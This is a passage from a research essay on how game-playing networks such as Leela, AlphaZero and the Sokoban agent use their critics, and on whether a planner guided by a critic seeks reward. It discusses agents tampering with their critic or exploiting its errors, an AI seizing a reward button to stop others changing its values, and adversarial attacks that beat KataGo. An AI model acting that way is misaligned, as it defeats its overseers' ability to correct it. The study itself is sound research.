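| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
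| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

On average, then, the two heads do not contradict each other when they receive the same input. Sandmann and colleagues checked this with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that follow it:

V(s) = Σ_m π(m|s) V(s_m)

Here π(m|s) is the policy's probability for move m, and V(s_m) is the value after that move. For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average win probability of 23.0 per cent, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. More than half of that 23.0 comes from the correct move, which the policy still gives an average probability of 16.9 per cent.

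The match holds on average but can fail in single positions. In the first puzzle of the earlier table, the correct move alone contributes 5.8 per cent × 99.8 per cent, or about 5.8 per cent, but the value head directly estimates only a 1.4 per cent chance of winning.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* that AlphaZero's training penalises errors in the policy head and the value head separately, but not disagreement between them. They trained small AlphaZero networks on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, where the true value of every position is known. In tic-tac-toe, the program learned to play perfectly, but its value head often predicted a loss in a won position while its policy head picked the winning move. The largest errors were in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

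In those examples, the policy is right and the value estimate is wrong, the reverse of the forgotten puzzles. A disagreement between the heads therefore does not reveal which one is more accurate. To measure the mismatch, Grupen and colleagues turned the values after each move into a policy:

π_v(a|s) = exp v(s_a) / Σ_b exp v(s_b)

They then calculated its Kullback–Leibler divergence from AlphaZero's usual policy. This also measures differences in confidence. If one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose, accurate values of 1 and −1 give the winning move a probability of only 48 per cent, so a policy that is certain of the same move would count as misaligned. The comparison by Sandmann and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends only on which of two moves has the higher estimate.

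### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

To test whether Leela misses these solutions because its look-ahead fails, Sandmann and colleagues used the forgotten puzzles to repeat the experiments of Jenner and colleagues. Replacing the activations on the target square of the third move (the player's second) again had an unusually large effect on the correct first move. By a criterion based on random squares, look-ahead was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

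Even when look-ahead is present, a preference for captures could have put the correct move on top at an earlier layer. In the first puzzle of the table, the queen capture already leads after layer 0, with 46 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was on top after layer 13, and cut head L12H12's connection from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

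The cut stopped the correct move from ranking first in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. Cutting all of the head's other 4,095 connections did so in 9.8 per cent. Also cutting the corresponding connection in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. In a control that cut one other strong connection in each head, it was 7.5 per cent.

Look-ahead is therefore necessary for many of the intermediate solutions. The percentages are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes, but simpler rules could still have been enough for a large share of the puzzles.

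Much of the reversal happens very late. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first after the last layer's attention step and loses that place only in the final feed-forward step. The figure after layer 13 is 43.7 per cent, so the last attention step often promotes the correct move just before the feed-forward step demotes it.

### Steering against safe play

Since Leela often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured it with the hand-made evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For each term c and layer ℓ, they calculated the average change that the layer's policy would bring about in one move:

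Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

If a layer gives 70 per cent probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30 per cent to a move that worsens it by 20, the weighted average change is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while their preference for moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king declined.

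This is a correlation, so the researchers intervened on the activations:

1. They calculated the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's preference for a given term. They averaged this direction over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares.
2. They added a multiple of the direction to the activations on every square, or subtracted it, and let the network finish its computation.
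3. They chose the strength of the change on a random half of 10,000 general puzzles and measured its effect on the other half. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

The best intervention reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 and raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. With the strength fixed at its best value for all 10,000 puzzles, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside the general set.

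As a control, Sandmann and colleagues tried 50 random directions, choosing the strength in the same way. The random directions had a much smaller average effect, so disturbing the network in an arbitrary direction does not explain the gain.

In 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push toward such moves would help. As a further control, Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 Stockfish terms separates these moves from the alternatives. Terms that separate them better tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related terms steered clearly better than this relation predicts.

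These controls make a preference for safe play a good explanation of many of the failures, but the recovered puzzles may not all involve a suppressed solution. The same steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles in which no layer had ranked the full solution first, so it can evidently make Leela find an aggressive line that no earlier readout favoured. Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence of an effect late in the network. In 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds arose in the final layer.

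Lin and colleagues found a similar case in a newer Leela network, involving the checkmate whose logit rose when they removed a feature for White's g2 pawn. The network normally gives the mating move 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Removing the g2 pawn from the board raises the mating move to 91.7 per cent, although the pawn plays no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues trace the mistake to features concerned with defence. The checkmate wins the game with or without the pawn, so a network that compared outcomes accurately would choose it in both positions.

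### The policy's training target

The policy head learned from visit counts, so Leela's choice in the forgotten puzzles may be what it was trained to choose. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on each puzzle with the settings of the run that produced the training data. They used the network under study, so the results approximate the targets that training would have used.

The search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The final policy gave the correct move a median probability of 15.9 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the readout after layer 13. Measured by the policy's training loss, that readout was closer to the target than the final policy was in 77.5 per cent of puzzles.

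Training would therefore have corrected Leela's choice if these positions had come up, but Sandmann and colleagues think they most likely never did. A preference for safe moves could lower the training loss on common positions and carry over to rare ones where it is wrong.

The same check exposes an error in the value head, which was trained on games between players that use search. Such players would nearly always find the solution. Multiplying the search's 93.1 per cent by the value head's estimate of 75.6 per cent after the solution gives about 70 per cent, far above the value head's direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. Both heads underestimate the winning line in a single pass.

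Search corrects the policy because it evaluates later positions. The table shows how often Leela plays the correct move in forgotten puzzles when it searches a limited number of positions, using either its normal policy or the policy read after layer 13.

| Positions searched | Final policy | Policy after layer 13 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
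| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

When the engine evaluates only one position, it plays the policy's first choice. With eight positions, it solves more than half of the puzzles, so the evidence against Leela's choice is often only a move or two away. Some puzzles remain unsolved at larger budgets, which shows how long the search can take to explore a good move that the policy considers unlikely.

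### A prior, an evaluation or an artefact

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead finds the solution and a learned prior for safe play overrides it. The steering results and the late reversal support this for a substantial share of the puzzles. The researchers do not identify which computation in the last feed-forward step causes the reversal, and they acknowledge that their account lacks a precise mechanism.

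The override could also be part of the policy's own evaluation of moves. Marking down risky moves is a way of ranking them, and it may be accurate in most positions. Although the last layer spoils some good solutions, it adds about 600 rating points. In solved puzzles, it raises the correct move's median probability from 46.9 to 79.5 per cent. Some of this rise is a selection effect, because a puzzle counts as solved only if the final policy gets it right, but the rating gain does not depend on that selection.

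On this view, look-ahead is one of several considerations that the final logit combines. The value head reads the same final activations, and its low win estimates on the original positions fit this account. Applying the value head to the activations after layer 13 would help test it. If the estimated chance of winning were high there and fell in the last layer, that layer would be changing the network's assessment of the position as well as its choice of move. If the estimate were low throughout, the network probably never computed that the line wins.

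The two accounts are compatible, because a prior for safe moves can be part of an implicit evaluation. Neither requires the policy to estimate the return from each move.

Another objection is that the readout itself makes solutions look forgotten. Activations from a middle layer normally go through further computation, so setting the later steps to zero gives the policy head unusual input. The definition also requires the correct move to rank first at only one earlier layer, which gives it many chances to qualify. Many solutions are captures, and the early layers favour captures, even losing ones.

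Several results limit this objection. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four additional Leela networks. Changing how the readout treats the biases in the later normalisation steps barely changed which puzzles counted as forgotten. Cutting the look-ahead connections changed the readout after layer 13 far more often than the control cuts did. The objection is therefore strongest for puzzles in which only an early layer favours the solution.

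The researchers selected the puzzles using readouts from the middle layers, but they compared the final policy's choice with the output of the complete value head. Even if every intermediate solution were an accident, the policy would still have chosen a move with a lower value estimate than an available alternative.

### Positions that Leela gets right

In solved puzzles, the policy and the value head usually favour the same move, as we would expect whether or not the policy evaluates outcomes. The forgotten puzzles show that the policy can choose a different move from a one-move search using the value head, but they don't show how the policy ranks moves when it chooses well. It might use a value-like estimate in familiar positions and rules of thumb in rare ones, or the same mixture of both everywhere.

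The preference for safe play probably helps Leela choose some correct moves, since steering against it caused 129 failures on puzzles that Leela normally solves. Aggression also works more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, because puzzle writers look for positions with a forcing win. The same steering could therefore weaken Leela in ordinary games.

A broader test would take a random sample of positions, use the value head to evaluate the position after each legal move, and compare the resulting ranking of moves with the policy's. The most useful cases would be those in which the policy chooses a better move than the one the value head ranks highest, which a deeper search could confirm. If the policy often chose better because of what happens several moves later, its look-ahead would be adding information that the value head's estimates after one move lack.

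## Why a planner guided by a critic is not thereby a reward-seeker

Nobody has shown that a critic's output selects the Sokoban network's plans or the moves of Leela's policy. In AlphaZero the critic does help select moves, because the programmers built its estimates into the search, and training might produce the same arrangement inside a network. Such a planner might seek reward, but having a critic that learns from reward is not enough to show that it does.

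### A test for reward-seeking

A reward-seeker is an agent that reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can have only one. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) introduced this test with an example about pizza, in which the reward is a signal in the eater's brain. Given the choice, a reward-seeker would take the signal without the pizza, while someone who cares about eating pizza would take the pizza without the signal.

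The test concerns choices, so an agent can pass it without representing reward or searching for it. High scores in ordinary play do not count as passing, because there the task and the reward come together. In Sokoban, an experimenter could separate them by giving a reward of 10 for reaching a certain square, even if no box moves, and nothing for solving the level. This is harder in chess, where a win is both the task and the reward. The experimenter would have to change the program that issues the rewards, for instance to give +1 for losing.

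The agent must also be able to tell which option is rewarded. A reward-seeker that wrongly expects solved levels to be rewarded will solve them, just as an agent that cares about boxes would.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Turner argues that reward shapes a network but does not automatically become its goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press it again. But training has strengthened computations about rubbish, and none of them gives the robot a reason to want to become more likely to press the button.

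One objection is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies the reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red thing in its environment. Training then favours reaching the goal and approaching red things just as strongly as it favours getting reward. Turner adds that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes but didn't make them aim at doing so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments that human brains do much besides searching for behaviour that earns reward, so human goals are weak evidence about trained networks.

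Reward-seekers are still possible under this argument. If an agent already chooses actions because it expects reward, a successful choice strengthens that motive too. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) cites humans as the best evidence for the opposing view, since brains learn partly by reinforcement and people often care somewhat about something close to reward.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly from the results of its actions. The Sokoban network was trained this way, but AlphaZero and MuZero were not, and neither was Leela's network, which learned by imitating a search. Turner had already said in the original essay that the choice of algorithm might affect whether an agent comes to aim at reward. The essay distinguished this from the claim that reward acts on a network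 by updating it, which holds for any algorithm that computes its updates from reward.

Planners need a separate argument because they can compare futures they have never experienced. A planner might choose a future with more reward even if no past update strengthened the actions that lead to it.

### The argument for planners

1. A planner pursues whatever its search ranks lines by.
2. This planner's search ranks lines by the estimates of its critic.
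3. The critic is a learned function of states, which training fitted to past rewards.
4. Such a function can differ from reward in situations where training did not separate reward from the things that accompanied it.

Guidance by a critic therefore does not show that a planner is a reward-seeker. The planner could still be one if its critic kept tracking reward when the task and the reward diverged, and it would then pass Turner's test. But someone would have to show that the critic does this.

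### Premise 1: a planner pursues what its search ranks by

A search's choice depends on more than how the critic ranks lines. In a short search, AlphaZero's policy head can outweigh a higher value estimate, and no search can select a line it never considers. A planner's critic might rate a button that delivers reward very highly, yet the planner might never examine a line that leads to the button. Its behaviour would then fail the test even though its criterion favours reward. Premise 1 therefore holds only for lines that the search examines for long enough, which adds another way for the inference from critic to reward-seeking to fail.

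A deeper disagreement is about what counts as the planner. The pseudonymous writer Gwern debated this with Turner in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. On Gwern's view, the search and the training that corrects it form one system. The critic's estimates come from reward, errors reduce reward, and further training and search remove the errors. Gwern compares the network to a cache, a store of already computed results that makes a program faster without changing which function it computes.

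This is a good description of AlphaZero during training, but a finished chess engine usually plays with fixed weights, and no later reward corrects it. A cache also returns old answers if the underlying data change and nobody refreshes it. In an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern accepts that the outer training process may have ended or may work too slowly to matter. The player, to which Turner's test applies, can therefore keep choosing something other than reward while the training system that produced it moves toward reward over months.

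### Premise 2: this search ranks by the critic

Premise 2 is false for some planners, apparently including the Sokoban network. It is only partly true for AlphaZero, because the search scores finished games by the rules.

Gwern bases the case for reward on those finished games. With enough simulations, the search would expand the whole tree of possible games, every line would end in a real result, and errors in the estimates would no longer matter. The network would then serve only to make the search faster. Gwern also cites how Go and chess programs of this kind play: they give up territory or pieces when ahead to make the win safer, and take large risks when behind. This makes sense for a program rewarded only for winning, whatever the margin, but a program that pursued captured pieces would not play this way. In Gwern's view, a search like this would even lose on purpose if losing brought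 more reward.

Other commenters support parts of this case. One distinguishes direct optimisation, in which a program searches for high reward when it acts, from habits that training has distilled from such searches. This commenter says that programs like AlphaGo combine the two. An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, optimised a mixture of predicted and actual reward, because it scored positions partly by playing random games to the end. That description fits AlphaGo well, but AlphaZero no longer uses random games, so its search uses actual results only when the tree reaches the end of a game.

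Turner replied that whether such a planner seeks reward depends on where most of the optimisation comes from. A tree search that scored lines of play directly by reward would target reward. AlphaZero's search mostly improves on a learned evaluator, which could track something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces.

Actual game results affect a move's score more as the game nears its end. Suppose 800 simulations pass through a move. In the middle of a game, 40 of them might reach a win, which the rules score as +1, while the other 760 end in critic estimates of 0.2. The average is 0.24, only 0.04 above the critic's estimate. Close to the end, 780 simulations might reach a win and only 20 end in an estimate of 0.2, for an average of 0.98 that comes almost entirely from actual wins.

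A chess program cannot search the full game tree from the opening, which Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 to contain about 10^120 possible games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on two much smaller games, Connect Four and Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar. Perfect play is known for both games, and when they compared the program's moves with it, they found that standard AlphaZero plays both strongly but not perfectly. Convergence in the limit therefore does not guarantee that a real search has removed its critic's errors.

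The sacrifices that Gwern mentions are good evidence against a crude aim such as collecting pieces. They don't show whether the planner aims at winning or at reward, because the two always coincided in training. A critic that had learned to recognise winning positions would favour the same sacrifices as one that had learned to predict reward.

Even an exhaustive search would follow its own rule for scoring finished games rather than the training reward, so it would not settle the matter in the way Gwern suggests. In AlphaZero, the search's rule is a copy of the one that determines the training reward. Suppose the developers changed the training program to give +1 for losses but left the copy in the search alone. A search that examined the whole tree would keep winning and receive a reward of −1 each time. If the developers changed the copy as well, the search would play to lose, as Gwern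 predicts.

A planner that searched completely and always had an accurate copy of the current reward function would pass Turner's test. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition and needs more computation than any machine could supply.

MuZero is further from that ideal because its search does not contain the rules. In video games it sums predicted rewards along each line, but a learned part of the network supplies these predictions, so a planner that sums them need not be seeking reward itself. If the environment starts to reward something else and the weights stay fixed, the search can keep adding up rewards that no longer exist. More simulations would bring it closer to the best line according to its learned model, but would not correct the model's mistakes.

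### Premise 3: the critic is a learned function of states

Because training fits the critic to predict reward, ranking lines by the critic might seem the same as ranking them by expected reward. Nick Bostrom takes roughly this view in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that one of Turner's opponents quoted in the comments on the 2024 post. Bostrom describes agents that gradually learn to assign values to states, and he regards these values as estimates of how useful each state is for getting reward. He argues that, insofar as such an agent has a final goal, it is always to maximise future reward, and experience only improves the agent's estimates of how to do so.

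An investor who chooses shares based on forecast profit fits this description. If the investor learns that a company has stopped paying dividends, they revise the forecast and choose differently. The investor can think about profit separately from any particular company, and treats the forecast as evidence about profit.

A critic need not have this kind of separation. In the Sokoban network's training levels, the return depends almost entirely on how many steps remain until every box is on a target. A function that estimates the steps left and converts them into a number between about −3 and 11 would be an excellent critic. Researchers could call its output a prediction of reward, because training fitted it to predict reward, or they could equally call it a measure of how close the level is to being solved. Both descriptions fit the output on every training level, and they imply different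 outputs only when reward stops depending on solving levels.

The critic's intended purpose does not settle which of these descriptions is correct. One objection to Turner's 2024 post is that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to maximise reward, and that it would be strange to hope for safety from their failure to do so. This is a reasonable argument against complacency, since a planner that pursues the wrong thing can be as dangerous as one that pursues reward. But premise 3 is about what the planner's critic has learned, not how much to worry about the planner.

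An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* adds a condition that makes Bostrom's view more plausible. An agent would pursue reward if it chose actions by their estimated future reward and were intelligent enough to make those estimates fairly accurate. This is right if the estimates stay accurate when earning reward and doing the task require different actions, but accuracy on training levels does not show that they would.

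### Premise 4: the critic can differ from reward

Some simple learning methods provably find the best policy for a given reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value estimate for every state and repeatedly passes reward information from each state to its neighbours. A large reward in a distant state eventually raises the estimates of all the states that lead there. In Turner's example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, value iteration with a complete table would sooner or later send the agent to fetch the drug.

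Learning from experience has such a guarantee only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Agents in complicated environments do not do this, and many would not survive it. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, noted in the comments on Turner's essay that exploring completely would include dropping an anvil on one's own head. A critic can therefore stay wrong about rewards the agent never encountered.

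Christiano doubted that missing experience explains enough. He argued that once an agent understands the world well enough, choosing whatever should lead to reward will tend to outperform completing the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion agreed perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. In Lukas Finnveden's example, an AI whose answers are rated by people can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating than by simply doing the task well.

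Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task go together in the agent's early experience, it may come to want the task, the reward or both. An agent that already wants the task and understands its situation might then avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward. Byrnes also pointed out that training does not always produce the policy with the slightly higher reward. Regularisation, which penalises some solutions, such as those with large weights, can favour a policy that earns a little less.

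The main limit of premise 4 is that it applies only to cases where training did not separate reward from the task. Christiano and Finnveden describe training in which the two separate repeatedly, so a critic that ignored the difference would keep making errors that training would correct. In Sokoban and chess, the environment computes the reward exactly from the board, and the agent can earn it only through the events that the designers chose to reward. Training is very different in this respect for an AI that people rate on thousands of different tasks.

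### An example in which the reward moves to a button

A hypothetical planner plays Sokoban by looking three moves ahead. It scores each line of moves by adding the expected step penalties to the critic's discounted estimate for the final position. The critic is accurate for the training levels, which use the Sokoban network's rewards. These levels also contain a button, a floor square that had no effect during training.

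After training, the developers freeze the weights and change the rewards. Stepping on the button now gives a reward of 11 and ends the level. Pushing the last box onto its target also ends the level but gives no reward. Each step still gives a reward of -0.1.

In the test level, the planner can place the last box in four moves or reach the button in three. From the button, it would need seven more moves to solve the level.

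| Line | Planner's score | Return under the training rewards | Return under the new rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Push the box onto the target | **9.66** | **9.66** | −0.38 |
| Walk to the button | 7.49 | 7.49 | **10.06** |

After three moves of the box line, one push remains and the critic estimates 10.9. The line therefore scores 9.66, which is the return of the four-move solution in the first Sokoban example. At the button, the critic estimates 8.52 because the box is still seven moves from its target, so the button line scores 7.49. The planner pushes the box and gets a return of −0.38, when the button line would have returned 10.06.

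So far, the planner may have made this choice only because nothing has told it about the change. Suppose its input also includes a display that correctly lists the current rewards. If the critic ignores the display, both scores stay the same, and the planner fails Turner's test because it takes the task without the reward even though the information was available to it. If the critic uses the display and predicts returns correctly from it, the button scores 10.06 and the box −0.38. The planner then walks to the button and, if it does so reliably, passes. The planner searches the same way in both cases, ranking lines by the critic's scores, and the results differ because of what the critic has learned to respond to.

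Gwern describes a simpler case of the same kind in *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A network without memory learns to pull the left of two levers, which gives reward. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. A recurrent network can switch levers after a few failures, even with its weights fixed, if it receives its past rewards as input and was trained with the reward switching between levers. Gwern uses the contrast to argue that ordinary model-free training can produce an agent that does pursue reward.

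If the developers let training continue in the Sokoban example, reward gradually changes the planner. Suppose the critic is a simple table that moves an estimate one tenth of the way toward each new result. The estimate for the position just before the last push starts at 10.9, and the result is now −0.1. Three visits lower the estimate to 9.80, then 8.81, then 7.92. The box line's score then drops to 6.94, below the button's 7.49, and the planner walks to the button for the first time. It does so because an outdated estimate still places a solution seven moves beyond the button. The new reward enters its training only when it gets there. In a neural network the estimates share weights, so the numbers would change differently, but reward would still act through the updates.

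A more sophisticated planner might foresee those updates. Turner argues that it could then avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the planner into an agent that leaves boxes where they are, and its current critic scores that future low. Jacob Cannell objected in the comments on the essay that an agent able to predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and would take the larger one. Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing habits long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain. Cannell's objection is convincing for an agent that chooses by predicted reward. For the planner in the example, correctly predicting that the button gives a reward of 11 changes nothing unless the critic gives weight to that prediction.

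### Three motives that a critic could serve

An agent guided by a critic could be seeking reward, a high output from the critic, or the states to which the critic responds. During training, solving a level achieves all three. Four invented options, all taking the same number of steps, distinguish these goals. The scores are on an arbitrary scale.

| Option | Reward | Present critic's score for the result | Critic's output afterwards | Box on target |
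|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Press the paying button | **10** | 2 | 2 | No |
| Push the box onto the target | 0 | 8 | 8 | **Yes** |
| Push the box into a pattern that misleads the critic | 0 | **9** | 9 | No |
| Flip a switch that fixes the critic's output at 100 | 0 | 2 | **100** | No |

A reward-seeker presses the button. An agent that wants a high output from its critic flips the switch, because the critic then outputs 100 whatever happens on the board. An agent that wants boxes on targets and understands all four options pushes the box onto the target.

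A planner of AlphaZero's type instead scores imagined results with its present critic, which gives the switch a 2 because the box has not moved. The planner therefore has no reason to tamper with its critic. But it pushes the box into the misleading pattern if its search finds that option, because the pattern scores 9. It behaves like an agent that seeks solved levels but is mistaken when the critic misjudges which positions are close to a solution.

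A single choice may not reveal an agent's motive. In a note to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI might seize control of the reward button to stop others from changing its values, without wanting the reward itself. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter would have to vary what the button does, for instance by offering one that delivers reward but gives the agent no control over its training.

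In several posts from late 2022, including *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner criticised designs in which one part of an agent proposes plans and aims for a high rating from another part, the evaluator. Such a proposer has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator rates too highly. As the proposer becomes more capable, it can find more of the evaluator's errors, so the evaluator would have to be correct about every plan the proposer might think of. Turner contrasted a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about a high rating from an imagined version of their mother, where only the second child would gain from a plan that fools the imagined mother.

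A search can end up with such plans even if no part of it looks for errors. Suppose 100 lines all have a true value of 0.5 and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.63 on average, or about 0.69 with 10,000 lines. Selecting the highest estimate favours lines that the critic overrates, and a wider search can make this worse. A deeper search can help because the critic then evaluates later positions, where a mistake may be easier to detect. AlphaZero's averaging also cancels some independent errors, but an error that the critic makes about every position of a certain type will remain.

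### Attacks on the Go program KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program with an AlphaZero-style search, plays far better than any human. In work that began in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it. This attacker could query KataGo's network during training and learned to exploit KataGo's particular weaknesses. Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at search settings that make KataGo superhuman.

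In the most successful attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's own stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo estimates that it is almost certain to win and plays elsewhere, although a few simple moves would save the group. By the time its estimate falls, it can no longer prevent the capture. The method is simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

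More search helped KataGo less than the convergence argument would lead one to expect. Even when it examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of its games to the attacker. In principle, an unlimited search would find the capture and correct the estimate, but in these games KataGo mostly searched lines that the network rated highly, and the network gave wrong estimates for nearly all the positions in which the ring was in danger.

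KataGo's reward in training came mainly from winning, but in these games its search relies on a mistaken value estimate, and it loses. This is direct evidence that a critic can differ from the true return on positions that were rare or absent in training, even in one of the strongest game-playing programs. It is much weaker evidence about motive, because a reward-seeker with the same mistaken estimate would also lose. The attacks therefore do not test whether KataGo would choose reward over winning. In addition, an outside attacker steers the game toward the error, whereas the proposer in Turner's posts looks for errors in its own agent's evaluator.

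KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The new attackers won 91 per cent of games against the network trained on the added positions, and 81 per cent against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutions pass information across the board, and the attackers won 78 per cent of games against it. The defences protected against some of the known attacks, but most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

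## When a planner's criterion does follow reward

KataGo lost those games because its search relied on wrong value estimates. A planner follows reward more closely if its search depends less on value estimates, or if those estimates change when the reward does. Four conditions can help: the search adds up true rewards, the critic is accurate, the network receives reward as an input, or training keeps adjusting the critic as the reward changes.

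### True rewards along the line

A search can score a line of moves by adding up the reward from each step and using the critic only for the final position. If those rewards match the ones the environment would give, the search follows reward as far ahead as it looks.

In the button example, the developers moved the reward from the last box to a button, but a planner looking three moves ahead still pushed the box. Suppose its search used the actual reward of each step. The button line would then include the reward of 11 and score 10.06. The box line would still score 9.66, because its last push lies one move beyond the search. The planner would therefore walk to the button, even with the same outdated critic. If it searched one move further, it would include the last push, which earns nothing, and the box line's score would drop to −0.38.

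Rewards that a learned model predicts, as in MuZero, have this effect only while the predictions are right.

Nobody has found the Sokoban network or Leela's network adding up rewards along a line of play, so neither appears to meet this condition. Leela with its tree search partly meets it near the end of a game, because the search scores finished games by the rules.

### An accurate critic and a deeper search

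A critic that always gave the best achievable return under the current rewards would lead a planner to the highest return, even with a one-step search. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives a limit on how much an imperfect critic can cost. Suppose the critic's estimate is never more than ε away from the best achievable return in any state. The planner looks H steps ahead and knows the correct rewards and next states along each line. Compared with perfect play, it loses at most

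2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)

The proof has three steps:

1. The planner picks the line with the highest sum of discounted rewards and the critic's discounted estimate for the final state.
2. The critic may overrate the end of this line by ε and underrate the end of the best line by ε. Both errors lie H steps away, so together they cost at most 2γ^H ε.
3. After H steps the planner makes a new plan and may lose the same amount again, discounted by another factor of γ^H. The losses add up to 2γ^H ε (1 + γ^H + γ^{2H} + …), which equals the formula above.

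For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, a one-step planner can lose up to 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 9. A ten-step planner can lose up to about 0.54, because γ^10 is about 0.349.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* states this result for a planner that replans after every step, but its proof needs the planner to carry out all H steps first. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a more general version and state this assumption explicitly. A planner that replans after every step can do worse, because it may give up reward to start one plan, switch to another, and never reach the state that made either look attractive.

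The limit for such a planner is 2γ^H ε / (1 − γ), which follows from two known results. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), looking D steps ahead reduces the largest error in a value estimate to at most γ^D ε. The first H − 1 steps of the search therefore leave an error of at most γ^{H−1} ε, and applying the one-step limit to that error gives the limit for the full search.

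| Steps of look-ahead | Largest loss if the planner completes each plan | Largest loss if it replans every step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 5.90 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

A deeper search of this kind depends less on the critic, because known rewards make up more of each line's score and discounting shrinks the critic's contribution. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a deep enough search is essentially optimal whatever the critic's quality. But the number of lines grows exponentially with depth, and so does the computation needed to search them.

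Searching deeper does not remove errors in the planner's model of its environment, and Sikchi and colleagues include a term for these errors in their limit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the critic's output lies between 0 and 10, and the predicted probabilities of the next state are off by at most one percentage point in total. With γ = 0.9, the term adds 1.8 to the limit at every depth, while searching ten steps ahead instead of one cuts the critic's share from 9 to 0.54.

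Chess programs like AlphaZero do not discount future rewards, so γ is 1. Multiplying the critic's error by γ at each level, which is how *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaZero's search, therefore leaves the error unchanged. In chess, a deeper search has to help in other ways, such as by reaching finished games.

Good planning also does not show that a search uses reward. In one experiment in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor. It still made consistent progress when rewards were removed from its search, which then ranked 64-step action sequences only by the critic's estimate for the final state.

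The Sokoban network's critic is accurate on ordinary levels, while Leela's misses many wins in the forgotten puzzles. A critic's accuracy matters mainly when Leela runs with its tree search, because neither network seems to use its critic's output to plan. Even if both critics were accurate under the training rewards, they would not remain accurate if the rewards changed.

### Reward as an input

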